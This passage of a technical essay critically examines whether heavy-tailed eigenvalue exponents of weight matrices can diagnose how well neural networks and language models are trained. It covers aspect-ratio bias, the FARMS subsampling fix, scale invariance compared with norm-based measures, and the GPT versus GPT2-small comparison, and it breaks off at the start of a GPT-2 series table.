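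Using α as a summary of the tail, without assuming that the tail follows a power law, avoids most of these objections. Many studies use α this way, and it can correlate with quality even if the power law is only approximate. *Diffract* (2026), which studies how to adapt language models to new domains, checks its fits by the KS distance, which measures how closely a power law fits but not whether another distribution fits better. However, α used this way depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold leaves the expected exponent unchanged only under a true power law; otherwise, α partly reflects where the fit begins. For the same matrices, He and colleagues found exponents mostly between 2 and 4 when they chose the threshold by KS search, and mostly between 1.8 and 2.6 when they fixed it at 0.1. Arguments that need a true exponent, such as those that give α = 2 a special meaning, also lose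 support.

### How the shape of a matrix changes α

The second objection would apply even if every fit were good. Both Marchenko–Pastur edges of an untrained matrix, σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², move towards σ² as the aspect ratio Q grows, so the spectrum narrows. No eigenvalue in a narrow spectrum can be far above the threshold, so the sum of logarithms in the formula for α is small and α is large.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The values in the table come from applying the Hill formula to the upper half of the Marchenko–Pastur density, with σ² = 1 and the threshold at the median. They are for very large matrices with the same aspect ratios.

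| Untrained matrix | Q | Range of eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue ÷ median | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 × 100 | 5.12 | 0.31 to 2.08 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 1600 × 100 | 16 | 0.56 to 1.56 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

None of these matrices has been trained, yet HT-SR's bands would place the first near the ideal value and the third near the boundary of undertraining. The exponents increase from top to bottom only because the shapes differ, but their levels also depend on the method. With the KS search, most of the untrained 512 × 512 layers that Mason-Williams and colleagues drew had exponents outside the range from 2 to 6.

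Hu and colleagues call this aspect-ratio bias and show it in real architectures. They initialised two image networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, without training them, so that no layer could be better trained than another. The usual Hill estimate still gave some layers much higher exponents than others. As they widened the networks, the final layer became more elongated and its exponent rose.

Their main trained example is the final layer of a network that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 100 categories. It is a 512 × 100 matrix, with an aspect ratio of 5.12. In trained versions of ResNet34 and VGG16, the usual method gave this layer a larger α than well-trained layers normally have. A program such as TempBalance would then treat the layer as undertrained and raise its learning rate only because of its shape.

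### Fitting blocks of equal shape

Hu and colleagues' remedy is FARMS, short for Fixed-Aspect-Ratio Matrix Subsampling. For an ordinary weight matrix it works as follows:

1. Choose one aspect ratio for the blocks and use it for every layer. Hu and colleagues usually take square blocks.
2. Slide a window of that shape across the matrix to cut out blocks, which may overlap.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of each block separately.
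4. Pool the eigenvalues of all the blocks into one list, which amounts to averaging their histograms.
5. Fit a single exponent to the pooled list with the Hill estimator.

On the 512 × 100 layer, a 100 × 100 window that moves down about 50 rows at a time yields nine overlapping blocks. The fit then has 900 eigenvalues to work with instead of 100, although overlapping blocks share weights and so don't provide nine times the information. If the layer were untrained, each block would have a spectrum from 0 to 4 in the units of the table, just like any other square matrix. (For convolutional layers Hu and colleagues pool eigenvalues across the positions of the filter, fit an exponent for each window location and average the exponents.)

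With FARMS, the untrained layers of ResNet34 and VGG19 had nearly equal exponents, and widening the network no longer changed the exponent of the final layer. This is the best evidence for the method, because we know in advance that untrained layers should look equally untrained. The exponents of the trained 512 × 100 layers fell towards the usual range, as expected if they are well trained, but there is no independent measurement of how well trained a single layer is.

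FARMS also changes what α measures. Suppose training has added one pattern spread evenly over all 512 rows. A block with 100 rows contains about a fifth of the pattern's squared strength, but the upper edge of its random part, before any division by N, is still about two fifths of the whole matrix's. A weak pattern that stands out in the whole matrix can therefore disappear into the random bulk of every block.

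The results also depend on the size and number of blocks. When Hu and colleagues used FARMS to guide the pruning of LLaMA-7B, the pruned model's perplexity ranged from about 79 to 99 across these settings, compared with 96 without FARMS. They chose such settings by the resulting models' performance, which is reasonable for pruning but doesn't show which setting measures heavy tails most accurately.

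Wilson and colleagues avoid cutting up the matrix by using the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution from *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. It describes the whole spectrum, and its parameter for the aspect ratio is separate from those that control how heavy the tail is. They fit it to the final layers of the image network ResNet50 and of Pythia-12B. Its parameters are not interchangeable with α, so existing tables of exponents can't be converted without refitting the models.

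### Comparing models whose layers differ in shape

The bias matters less when the models being compared have the same mix of shapes. In every size of GPT-2, each block contains matrices with aspect ratios of 3 (the stacked query, key and value weights), 1, 4 and 4, so shape should shift the mean exponents by similar amounts. Splitting the stack replaces one matrix of ratio 3 with three of ratio 1, which is another reason not to compare averages from studies that treat the stack differently.

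Matrix shapes often differ between model families. The key and value matrices are 4096 × 4096 in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, where several query heads share each key and value head, they are 1024 × 4096, an aspect ratio of 4. Even if both sets of matrices were equally well trained, Llama 3 8B could have the higher mean exponent because of this difference in shape.

The size of this bias is hard to estimate. Hu and colleagues demonstrated it with the Hill estimator, whose fit can extend well into the random bulk, where the aspect ratio has its full effect. Shape should matter much less in a genuine power-law tail far above the bulk, because for very large matrices of independent heavy-tailed entries, the predicted exponent 1 + μ/2 does not depend on the aspect ratio. The bias is therefore probably worst in layers whose tails are short or doubtful, and the likelihood tests provide little evidence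 that language models have longer or clearer tails. Well-trained models often differ in ᾱ by only 0.1 or less, while changing the aspect ratio of an untrained matrix from 1 to about 5 can move α by more than 1.5. Even a small part of that effect could reverse a ranking between model families, though it would probably not hide a layer whose exponent had stayed near 10.

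## Why prefer a measure that ignores the scale of the weights?

The main alternatives to α among measures that need no data are norms, which describe how large a layer's weights are. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues, and the squared spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. One reason to use norms is that statistical learning theory's bounds on the generalization gap grow with the norms of the weight matrices, so a model with smaller norms should generalize better, other things being equal. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, call norms scale measures and α a shape measure. The argument for a shape measure is that a network's norms can change greatly without changing its outputs.

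### What rescaling does to each measure

Multiplying every weight in W by a constant c multiplies each eigenvalue by c² but leaves α unchanged, because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. The threshold search still selects the same tail, because every candidate threshold is also multiplied by c² and the KS distances stay the same. The norms do change, because log(c²λ_max) = log λ_max + 2 log c. The weighted exponent α̂ multiplies this logarithm by α, so it changes by 2α log c.

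| Measure of one layer | Formula | Effect of multiplying W by c |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm (squared) | log Σλᵢ | rises by 2 log c |
| Log spectral norm (squared) | log λ_max | rises by 2 log c |
| Weighted exponent α̂ | α log λ_max | rises by 2α log c |
| Log α-norm | log Σλᵢ^α | rises by 2α log c |
| Exponent α | 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min) | none |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ_max | none |
| Rate r of a truncated power law | r in λ^(−β) e^(−rλ) | falls by a factor of c² |

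If we multiply the weights by 10, the eigenvalues in the earlier tail of 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and 12 are multiplied by 100. The exponent stays at 2.44, but α̂, using base-10 logarithms, rises from 2.44 × log 12 = 2.63 to 2.44 × log 1200 = 7.51. If we divide the weights by 10 instead, λ_max falls to 0.12 and α̂ to −2.25.

Yang and colleagues class both r and the rate of a plain exponential fit as shape measures, although both have units of 1/λ and so change with the scale of the weights. They class the stable rank as partly a scale measure, although it is a ratio of eigenvalues and does not depend on scale. The size of the weights could therefore partly explain why r tracks quality in some of their experiments. Multiplying r by λ_max would remove its dependence on scale.

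Multiplying the weights of two layers by the same factor can reverse their ranking by α̂. Suppose two layers each have 500 tail eigenvalues drawn from an ideal power law, with α = 2 in the first layer and α = 4 in the second. The largest eigenvalue is typically about 500^(1/(α−1)) times the threshold, which is 500 times in the first layer and 8 times in the second. With both thresholds at 1, α̂ is about 5.4 for the first layer and 3.6 for the second. Smaller values are supposed to be better, so the layer with the lighter tail ranks higher. If we multiply all the weights in both layers by 10, α̂ becomes 9.4 and 11.6, and the layer with the heavier tail ranks higher.

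Anyone who uses α̂ therefore has to choose a scale. Martin and colleagues mostly use the weights without rescaling them, but they multiply the matrices from k × k convolutional filters by k/√2 to make their scale comparable to that of other layers. Dividing WᵀW by N, which is common in random matrix theory, would lower α̂ by α log N, or by 9 for a layer with α = 3 and 1,000 rows.

### Why scale says little about what a network computes

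Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying its input by a positive constant b multiplies its output by b, so a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ computes the same function as one with bW₁ and W₂/b. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for each of the norms and for α̂ and the α-norm, one can choose b to make a layer's value larger or smaller than any given positive number, but the choice of b does not affect the exponent α.

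They add that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion. This is only partly true for the averages that Martin and colleagues use, which are averages of logarithms. The sum log(b²λ₁) + log(λ₂/b²), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest eigenvalues of the two layers, does not depend on b, so the mean log norm stays the same. The mean α̂ changes by (α₁ − α₂) log b, so it stays the same only if the layers' exponents, α₁ and α₂, are equal.

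Normalisation layers remove this protection. They rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding matrix by c changes the mean log norm but not the network's output, even if no other matrix is adjusted. Transformers usually allow less of this rescaling, because each block adds its output to a running sum and the normalisation acts on that sum. Multiplying everything that feeds the sum by the same constant leaves the normalised result unchanged, but rescaling one matrix alone changes how much its block contributes.

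Training settings determine much of the scale of a language model's weights. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models with various learning rates and weight decays. Once training had settled, the singular values were proportional to the square root of the learning rate divided by the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay divided them all by about √2, which halves the eigenvalues, but the shape of the spectrum stayed nearly the same. Fan and colleagues judged the shape from plots of the singular values and did not fit exponents, so they could have missed a shift of 0.1 in α.

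The top singular values also grew with the model's width, roughly as its 0.75 power when the other settings were fixed. Doubling the width would thus raise λ_max, the square of the largest singular value, by a factor of about 2.8, whether or not the wider model was better.

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) gives an exact result for an idealised case in which the loss does not depend on the scale of the weights. The theorem covers two AdamW runs in which weight decay removes the same fraction of the weights per step. The second run starts from weights C times as large and uses a learning rate C times as high. At every step, the two runs produce the same function, and the second run's weights are still C times as large.

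Something close to this seems to happen in real language models. Fan and colleagues searched over weight decay and learning rate and found that, in the best combinations, higher weight decay went with a lower learning rate. The models trained with these combinations reached almost identical losses. Their square-root rule implies that doubling the weight decay and halving the learning rate would halve the singular values. The log spectral norm would then fall by 0.6 with almost no change in quality.

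The scale of the weights does carry some information about training, however. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks the weights of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Their scale moved toward a value proportional to the same square root, but with a delay as the learning rate rose and fell. While the weights were growing, the learning signal accounted for 88 to 94 per cent of the upward push. Early in a run, larger weights may therefore indicate that the model has learned more, which is the opposite of what the bounds from learning theory imply. Later, the decay of the learning rate has more influence on the norms.

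### Scale Collapse

Martin and colleagues call it Scale Collapse when compressing, fine-tuning or otherwise altering a model sharply changes the norms of one or more layers but hardly changes the other layers. A few layers can then shift the average norm.

Their first example is ResNet20, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the original with a version compressed by Group Regularization, a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero to make the network smaller. The original classified 91.45 per cent of the test images correctly and the compressed version 91.02 per cent. Among the other ResNets that Martin and colleagues had examined, more accurate models had smaller norms, but here the original had larger spectral norms on average than the compressed version. The mean exponent ᾱ was smaller in the original, as expected for the more accurate model.

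The paper is inconsistent about whether the norms shrink or grow. It first says that several layers have "unexpectedly small" spectral norms after compression, which agrees with the comparison of averages. A page later, it attributes the anomaly to two convolutional layers whose norms "increase spuriously". Shrinkage is more likely, because two of the three statements imply it and Group Regularization is designed to shrink weights.

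This case is weak evidence for α. The difference in accuracy is 43 of the 10,000 test images, for one pair of models, and could be largely chance. The results for the exponents were also mixed. Two layers of the original model had values far above 6 and the compressed version had no such layers, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that compression improved those parts of the network. The case does illustrate how a norm can mislead, because a penalty made the weights smaller without making the model better. Martin and colleagues describe a second, more important case in language models, where the poorly trained GPT has smaller norms than GPT-2.

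### Where norms and α̂ did well

Among well-trained image models, the scale of the weights often predicted accuracy well. Martin and colleagues examined four series of public models. The models in each series share a basic design and differ mainly in depth. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to each measure accounts for.

| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | α̂ | Log α-norm |
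|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | **0.98** | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | **0.96** | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | **0.89** | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In every series, lower values of these measures went with higher accuracy. The spectral norm tracked accuracy best in VGG and DenseNet, and α̂ tracked it best in the two ResNet series. The log α-norm usually behaves much like α̂ because the largest eigenvalue dominates its sum. For the six-eigenvalue tail, the log α-norm is 2.75 and α̂ is 2.63.

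Three of the series have only four to six models, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would score well on them. This makes ResNet-1K the most informative row. The table also leaves out ᾱ. Martin and colleagues write that ᾱ predicts trends within such series, for example as depth changes, less well than α̂, and they recommend it for telling poorly trained models from well-trained ones. The early success of "power-law measures" at ranking good models therefore came from α̂, which depends on scale.

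The larger survey of image models covers 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. α̂ has a higher R² than the spectral norm in 18 of them and a lower one in 9. The gap can be large in either direction. For ShuffleNet, R² is 0.80 for α̂ and 0.06 for the spectral norm, while for ResNets trained to tell bird species apart, it is 0.08 for α̂ and 0.95 for the spectral norm. Even for VGG, the result depends on the sample. In a separate collection of 12 VGG models, the R² of α̂ drops to 0.27, while that of the spectral norm reaches 0.75.

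Martin and Mahoney separated the two components of α̂ using about 150 small image networks released for a 2020 contest on predicting generalization. The networks came in groups. Those in the same group had the same depth but differed in training settings such as batch size and weight decay. The next table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, from −1 to 1) between each measure and test accuracy, averaged over the groups. A negative τ means that accuracy tends to rise as the measure falls, which both learning theory and HT-SR predict.

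| Measure | VGG-like networks (6 groups) | Network-in-Network models (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| ᾱ | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| α̂ | 0.11 | −0.53 |

When only the training settings varied, ᾱ had the predicted sign in both collections and the spectral norm had the opposite sign. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the Network-in-Network models across depths, more accurate models had smaller spectral norms, as learning theory predicts, but larger mean exponents. This is a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Martin and Mahoney conclude that the scale of the weights reflects large changes in architecture, and the shape of the spectrum the finer effects of training.

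Martin and Mahoney credit the success of α̂ to its use of both α and the spectral norm, and in the Network-in-Network models it did avoid the paradox. In the VGG-like models, its correlation with accuracy was close to zero because the spectral norm rose with accuracy while α fell, and these opposing trends mostly cancelled when the two were multiplied. They suspect that many of these networks were overtrained. Ignoring scale helped α when depth was fixed, but left it with no way to correct for differences in depth.

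### What the invariance misses

The scale of the weights sometimes affects what a model computes, and α then leaves out something important. The last matrix of a language model produces a score for each possible next word, and the differences between scores determine the probabilities. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent, so the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying the last matrix by 10 raises the odds to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The model's first choice and every layer's α stay the same, but perplexity becomes much worse because the model is now almost certain even when it is wrong. Multiplying only the query matrices by 10 would also leave α unchanged, but it would disrupt a typical model by making its attention far more selective.

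The opposite failure is also possible: α can change while the function stays the same. The ReLU argument works for single neurons as well as whole layers. One can multiply the weights going into one neuron by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10. If W₁ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with both eigenvalues equal to 1, this turns it into

diag(10, 1), with eigenvalues 100 and 1.

This rescaling changes the shape of the spectrum but not what the network computes. In the six-eigenvalue example, suppose each eigenvalue belongs to a separate neuron and we rescale the neuron with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue rises from 12 to 1,200, and with the same threshold, α falls from 2.44 to 1.68. Under the rule of thumb, the layer moves from the well-trained range to the possibly overfit range.

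Language models have the same freedom. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, describes it for SwiGLU, the feed-forward design of Llama-style models, where one can multiply a single channel of one matrix by a constant and divide the matching channel of the next matrix by it. Attention allows much more. As *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains, one can multiply a head's query matrix W_Q by any invertible matrix M if one also multiplies its key matrix W_K by the inverse transpose of M, because

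(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

and the attention scores depend only on this product. The value and output matrices allow a similar exchange. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, when the matrices have full rank, such changes of basis account for all the equivalent settings of grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share a key and value head.

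If M only rotates or reorders the coordinates, the singular values and α stay the same. A general M can change a single head's query spectrum arbitrarily. Choosing M = (W_QᵀW_Q)^(−1/2) D, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, gives (W_Q M)ᵀ(W_Q M) = D². The head's eigenvalues are then the squares of the numbers chosen for D, while the attention scores stay the same. Rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order, restricts the choice of M for queries and keys. Kim notes that it still permits a separate constant for each head and does not restrict the exchange between value and output matrices.

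Fitting the exponent to the product W_Q W_Kᵀ would avoid the problem in attention, because M does not affect the product. But the product for one head has only as many non-zero eigenvalues as the head has dimensions, which is 64 in the smallest GPT-2. A spectrum that small would rarely have the 50 tail eigenvalues that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend.

These examples weaken the argument that Mason-Williams and colleagues draw from their theorem, that it would be unreasonable to expect norms to predict quality at all because rescaling can change them arbitrarily. Norms did track accuracy in most of the image series above. Their reasoning would also rule out α, since unequal rescaling changes α too. (Their own argument against α uses a different intervention, replacing trained layers with random weights.) A measure that can be manipulated may still be informative about models that nobody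 has manipulated, as long as training doesn't itself rescale the weights arbitrarily.

Some evidence suggests that the scales of paired matrices don't drift far apart in training. Kim examined eight public models and calculated how much their paired matrices would have to be rescaled to make the two norms in each pair equal. The factors all lay between 0.837 and 1.077. Weight decay may partly explain this, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest for a freely rescalable pair when the two norms are equal. The effects of the largest and smallest factors on the eigenvalues differ by a factor of less than 1.7. That is too little to make a well-trained layer look untrained, but it is harder to rule out a shift of 0.1 in α, which would be enough to reorder good models. Kim's check also covers only simple rescaling, not general changes of basis.

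Compression is a common exception. Kim points out that some methods for storing weights at lower precision first even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers, or move scale from the activations into the weights, without changing what the model computes. If this rescaling differs from channel to channel, it changes α. A compressed copy can therefore have a different exponent from the original model even if the two give the same answers.

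## Can the exponent tell a poorly trained language model from a well-trained one?

The claim that α separates poorly trained language models from well-trained ones began with a single comparison. Martin and colleagues measured GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, and GPT2-small, the smallest of its successors. They regard GPT as poorly trained and GPT2-small as well trained. The plain exponent α ranked GPT2-small higher, as expected, but the norms and the weighted exponent α̂ ranked GPT higher.

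### GPT against GPT2-small

Both models have 12 transformer blocks, and the matrices in those blocks have the same shapes. Aspect-ratio bias therefore affects both models alike, which is rarely true when people compare language models from different families. Martin and colleagues analysed 49 matrices from each model, leaving out the first embedding layers, and used no text or test scores. (The blocks contain only 48 matrices, and the paper doesn't explain the extra one. A single matrix with an exponent of 12 instead of 4 would raise ᾱ by 0.16.)

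| Average over 49 matrices | GPT | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | 1.64 | 2.04 |
| Log spectral norm | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| Weighted exponent α̂ | 7.01 | 9.62 |
| Log α-norm | 7.28 | 9.87 |

Smaller values are supposed to be better in every row, so all four measures favour GPT. These are not four independent failures, because all four depend on the scale of the weights. The average log spectral norm is 0.82 higher in GPT2-small, which means that a typical layer's largest eigenvalue is more than six times as large. (The Frobenius row must refer to the norm before squaring, since the sum of a layer's eigenvalues cannot be smaller than the largest of them. Squaring it would double both figures and leave their order the same.)

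Martin and colleagues attribute the reversal to Scale Collapse, because many of GPT's layers have unusually small spectral norms. They had no unaffected earlier version of GPT for comparison, so the diagnosis depends on the pattern of norms within GPT and the contrast with GPT2-small.

They report that GPT2-small has the smaller mean and median exponent, but they don't give ᾱ for either model. Their table allows a rough estimate. Dividing α̂ by the average of log λ_max gives

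Σ αₗ log λ_max,ₗ / Σ log λ_max,ₗ,

where l runs over the matrices. This is an average of α in which matrices with larger norms count for more. It comes to 4.08 for GPT and 3.79 for GPT2-small. The second figure is close to the unweighted mean of 3.87 that Mason-Williams and colleagues found for the same model. GPT's unweighted mean would be higher than 4.08 if its largest exponents belong to the layers with unusually small norms, since those layers count for little in the weighted average.

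The estimate also shows why α̂ failed. From GPT to GPT2-small the weighted average of α falls by 7 per cent, but the average log λ_max rises by 48 per cent, so their product rises by 37 per cent.

### A few large exponents or a lower average?

When Martin and colleagues plotted α against depth, the exponents of each model formed two groups. In GPT, one group stays near 4 at every depth and the other rises to about 12 in the later layers. In GPT2-small, the first group stays near 3.5 and the second rises only slightly, with no exponent above 6.

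GPT2-small's typical exponents are therefore about half a point lower than GPT's, and it has no very large ones. The mean combines these two differences and can hide which one matters. Suppose 44 of a model's 49 matrices have α = 4 and the other five have α = 12. The mean is 4.82, but the median is still 4. If we count every exponent above 6 as 6, the mean drops to 4.20. So three quarters of the mean's excess over 4 comes from how far the five large exponents exceed 6, and by Martin and colleagues' own account, the fit can't reliably determine the size of exponents that large.

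They take GPT's large exponents to mean that a power law describes those layers poorly. Such spectra usually look like a random bulk that tapers off, or a bulk with a few separate large eigenvalues. GPT's large α values therefore largely reflected the lack of a heavy tail in some layers, which the share of layers with α above 6 would measure more reliably than ᾱ.

Good models can also have layers with large exponents. Some layers of the DenseNet image classifiers reach about 8. The larger GPT-2 models have more such layers than the smaller ones. Martin and colleagues suggest that these layers are undertrained even though the model as a whole is good. That may be right, but a few such layers are not enough evidence that a model is poorly trained.

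The rule of thumb's lower limit is a problem too, because treating every layer with an exponent below 2 as overfit would flag many models in ordinary use. In a survey of nearly 10,000 matrices from hundreds of pretrained models, 10 to 20 per cent of the exponents were below 2.

### Correlation Flow

Martin and colleagues explain the difference between the two plots with an idea they call Correlation Flow, which holds that a network should perform well when information passes easily from layer to layer. They suppose that a layer with a small α has captured correlations in the data at many scales, and so passes on more of the information. Exponents that stay small and stable across depth would then indicate good flow, while a steep rise like GPT's would indicate that the later layers pass on less.

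The idea came from image models. In ResNet152, the deepest of its series, α stays near 2 from the earliest layers almost to the end. In the VGG models it climbs from about 2 or less to about 5 through the convolutional layers and then drops to between 2 and 2.5 in the last three layers. In the DenseNets it varies erratically.

These plots don't all support the hypothesis. The deepest model in the VGG series is the most accurate, but adding depth mainly extended the rise in α across layers and gave the later convolutional layers larger exponents. If small, stable exponents made a VGG model good, the shallowest model should have done best. Martin and colleagues note that the pattern of α across layers depends on the architecture, and they advise caution when comparing very different designs.

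No one measured the flow of information in these comparisons, so Correlation Flow remains an interpretation of the exponents. This interpretation also fits transformers less well, because their running sum carries information past a block even if that block contributes nothing useful. A layer with a large α therefore doesn't necessarily obstruct the layers after it.

### What else differed between the two models

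Martin and colleagues describe GPT and GPT2-small as the same model, with GPT trained on low-quality data and GPT2-small on high-quality data. They write that OpenAI trained GPT on a "deficient data set" because of concerns about misuse, which left it "interesting but not fully functional".

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI present BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, as a good choice because its long continuous passages let the model learn from distant context. After further training on labelled examples, GPT beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 language tasks. It was Martin and colleagues, not the OpenAI researchers, who called the data "deficient", although it is fair to call the books a narrow sample of written English.

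The data were not the only difference. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, call their smallest model equivalent to the original GPT, but they list several changes to the design and training:

| | GPT | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | BooksCorpus | WebText: 40 GB from about 8 million web documents |
| Layer normalisation | after each part of a block | before each part, and once more at the end |
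| Initial weights | one random distribution for all matrices | scaled down in the layers that write to the running sum |
| Vocabulary | about 40,000 word fragments | 50,257 |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Examples per update | 64 | 512 |

Any of these changes could have affected the spectra. The placement of layer normalisation is a serious candidate because it affects how well each layer trains. *Mix-LN* (2024) compares Llama-style models with different placements. When normalisation came after each part, as in GPT, the early layers received very weak training signals at the start of training. When it came before each part, as in GPT-2, the signals weakened in the later layers instead, and most layers after the first could be removed from a 130-million-parameter model with negligible loss.

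If weak training signals led to large exponents, however, GPT's largest exponents should be in its early layers, but they are in its later ones. Normalisation may still have contributed in some other way. The *Mix-LN* result is also a reason to doubt that GPT2-small's flat exponents show that its later layers contribute much.

The change in initialisation could have lowered the exponents of GPT2-small. Scaling down a random matrix doesn't change its α, but it shrinks the random bulk of its spectrum. If training added the same pattern to a scaled and an unscaled matrix, the pattern would stand out further from the bulk in the scaled one, and the fit could return a heavier tail, meaning a lower α. Only some of the matrices in each block are scaled down, so this might affect one of the two groups of exponents more than the other. No one seems to have tested this on GPT-2.

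The difference in batch size, by contrast, should have pushed the exponents in the opposite direction from the observed result. GPT processed 32,768 tokens per update (64 sequences of 512), and GPT2-small processed sixteen times as many. In Martin and Mahoney's experiment with a small image network, smaller batches produced heavier tails, which correspond to lower exponents. If the same held here, GPT's smaller batches would have given it lower exponents than GPT2-small.

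### In what sense was GPT poorly trained?

HT-SR associates a large α with undertraining, but GPT had plenty of training in the ordinary sense. OpenAI trained it on BooksCorpus for 100 passes. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues put the corpus at about the size of a billion-word benchmark, so the training covered roughly 100 billion words, counting repeats.

The GPT-2 models, however, "still underfit WebText", according to Radford and colleagues, and their perplexity on held-out text was still improving with more training. If "undertrained" means that further training would help, then GPT-2, the supposedly well-trained model, was undertrained by OpenAI's own account.

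Work on training budgets uses "overtrained" in a different sense, to mean trained on much more data than is optimal for a model's size. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) concludes that OpenAI overtrained its GPT-2 models in this sense, by modern standards. The models could still be underfitted, since a small model can keep improving long after training a larger one would have been more efficient.

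Thomas also trained GPT-2-style models that predicted test text better than OpenAI's small model but did worse in an evaluation after instruction fine-tuning. Even among models of this type, which one is better can depend on the test.

Martin and colleagues don't report results for GPT and GPT2-small on the same test. They infer that GPT2-small is better because it was trained on a larger and better dataset. OpenAI's published scores don't settle which model is better, because its researchers mostly tested GPT after fine-tuning it on each task and GPT-2 without fine-tuning. GPT2-small is very likely the better general model of English text, because its training data were much more varied. But then its lower exponents may reflect that variety rather than the amount or quality of its training.

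A single pair of models can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't establish that α separates good models from bad ones, because a measure unrelated to quality would order one pair correctly half the time. One model has exponents as high as 12, and the other has none above 6. A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident of fitting, but the comparison doesn't show which of the many differences between the models caused it.

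### Other finished models

Martin and colleagues mention that early versions of BERT, another family of language models, also had many very large exponents and that improved versions had fewer, but they don't show those results. Few later studies have tested the exponent on finished language models independently known to be undertrained or damaged.

The later comparison most like the GPT one used much larger models. Martin and Hinrichs found that every layer of Falcon-40B had an exponent between 2 and 6, while a Llama model had very many layers above 6 and a few below 2. (They refer to the Llama model by several names, including Llama-40b and Llama-65b.) They interpret the layers above 6 as underfit and those below 2 as overfit, and suggest that the overfit layers compensate for the underfit ones, with some loss of performance. To support this, they reduced the number of trainable parameters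 in a small network and found that the dominant layer developed a very heavy tail.

That experiment makes the compensation explanation more plausible, but it does not show that the Llama layers were badly trained. Martin and Hinrichs infer the poor training from the exponents, so the same comparison can't confirm that the exponents detect poor training. The two models also come from different families, so differences in matrix shape and architecture may affect the exponents, which was much less of a problem in the GPT comparison.

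Some developers already rely on the diagnosis. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running WeightWatcher on successive checkpoints of Bielik, a Polish language model, during training on preferences between answers. The team looked for layers that might be over- or undertrained and used the results to adjust training and choose between versions. To find out whether this helped, they would have needed a comparable run in which they made these decisions without α.

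Models measured during training provide better evidence, because the amount of training is known. In He and colleagues' largest translation model, the exponent of one matrix fell steeply early in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports that, in small networks that are not language models, α fell towards 2 as test accuracy rose, and a further drop below 2 was an early sign of the later loss of accuracy. Both studies compare stages of the same network, with the same architecture. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only one stage and must judge its exponents against a fixed range.

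Mason-Williams and colleagues deliberately damaged GPT2-small and GPT2-large by replacing one trained matrix at a time with random weights. They then measured the matrix's new α and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, and did this ten times for each matrix. The average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between α and performance was −0.04 for the small model and −0.13 for the large one, which they take as evidence that α has no predictive power.

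These correlations are weaker evidence against detection than they look, because they include only random matrices. They show that differences in α among random matrices don't predict how much harm each one does, but a detector has to distinguish random matrices from trained ones. The exponent did reasonably well at this. Where the replacement left performance intact, most of the random matrices had exponents far outside the range from 2 to 6.

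The replacement often made almost no difference to the model, which is a harder problem for α. Suppose a random matrix with α = 20 replaces one with α = 4. In GPT2-small, this would raise ᾱ by 16/49, or about 0.33, slightly more than the estimated gap of 0.29 between GPT and GPT2-small in the weighted average. A large α may correctly identify a layer that has learned nothing, even when losing what that layer had learned barely affects the model's performance.

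## Does the exponent rank well-trained models within and across families?

GPT stood out from GPT2-small because some of its layers had exponents as high as 12. Well-trained models rarely differ so clearly, and their mean exponents, ᾱ, are often within a few tenths of each other. ᾱ can therefore rank them only if such small differences track quality. Ranking should be easiest within a family, where one developer has trained several sizes of the same design. It is harder across families because architecture, training data and matrix shapes all change.

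### The GPT-2 series

GPT-2 is a good family for a test because OpenAI trained all four sizes on the same web text. The models have 12, 24, 36 and 48 blocks, with progressively wider matrices. Every block has the same mix of aspect ratios, so differences in shape shouldn't affect the comparison. The larger models also predict text better, so if ᾱ tracks quality, it should fall with each increase in size.

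| Measure | small | medium | large | xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
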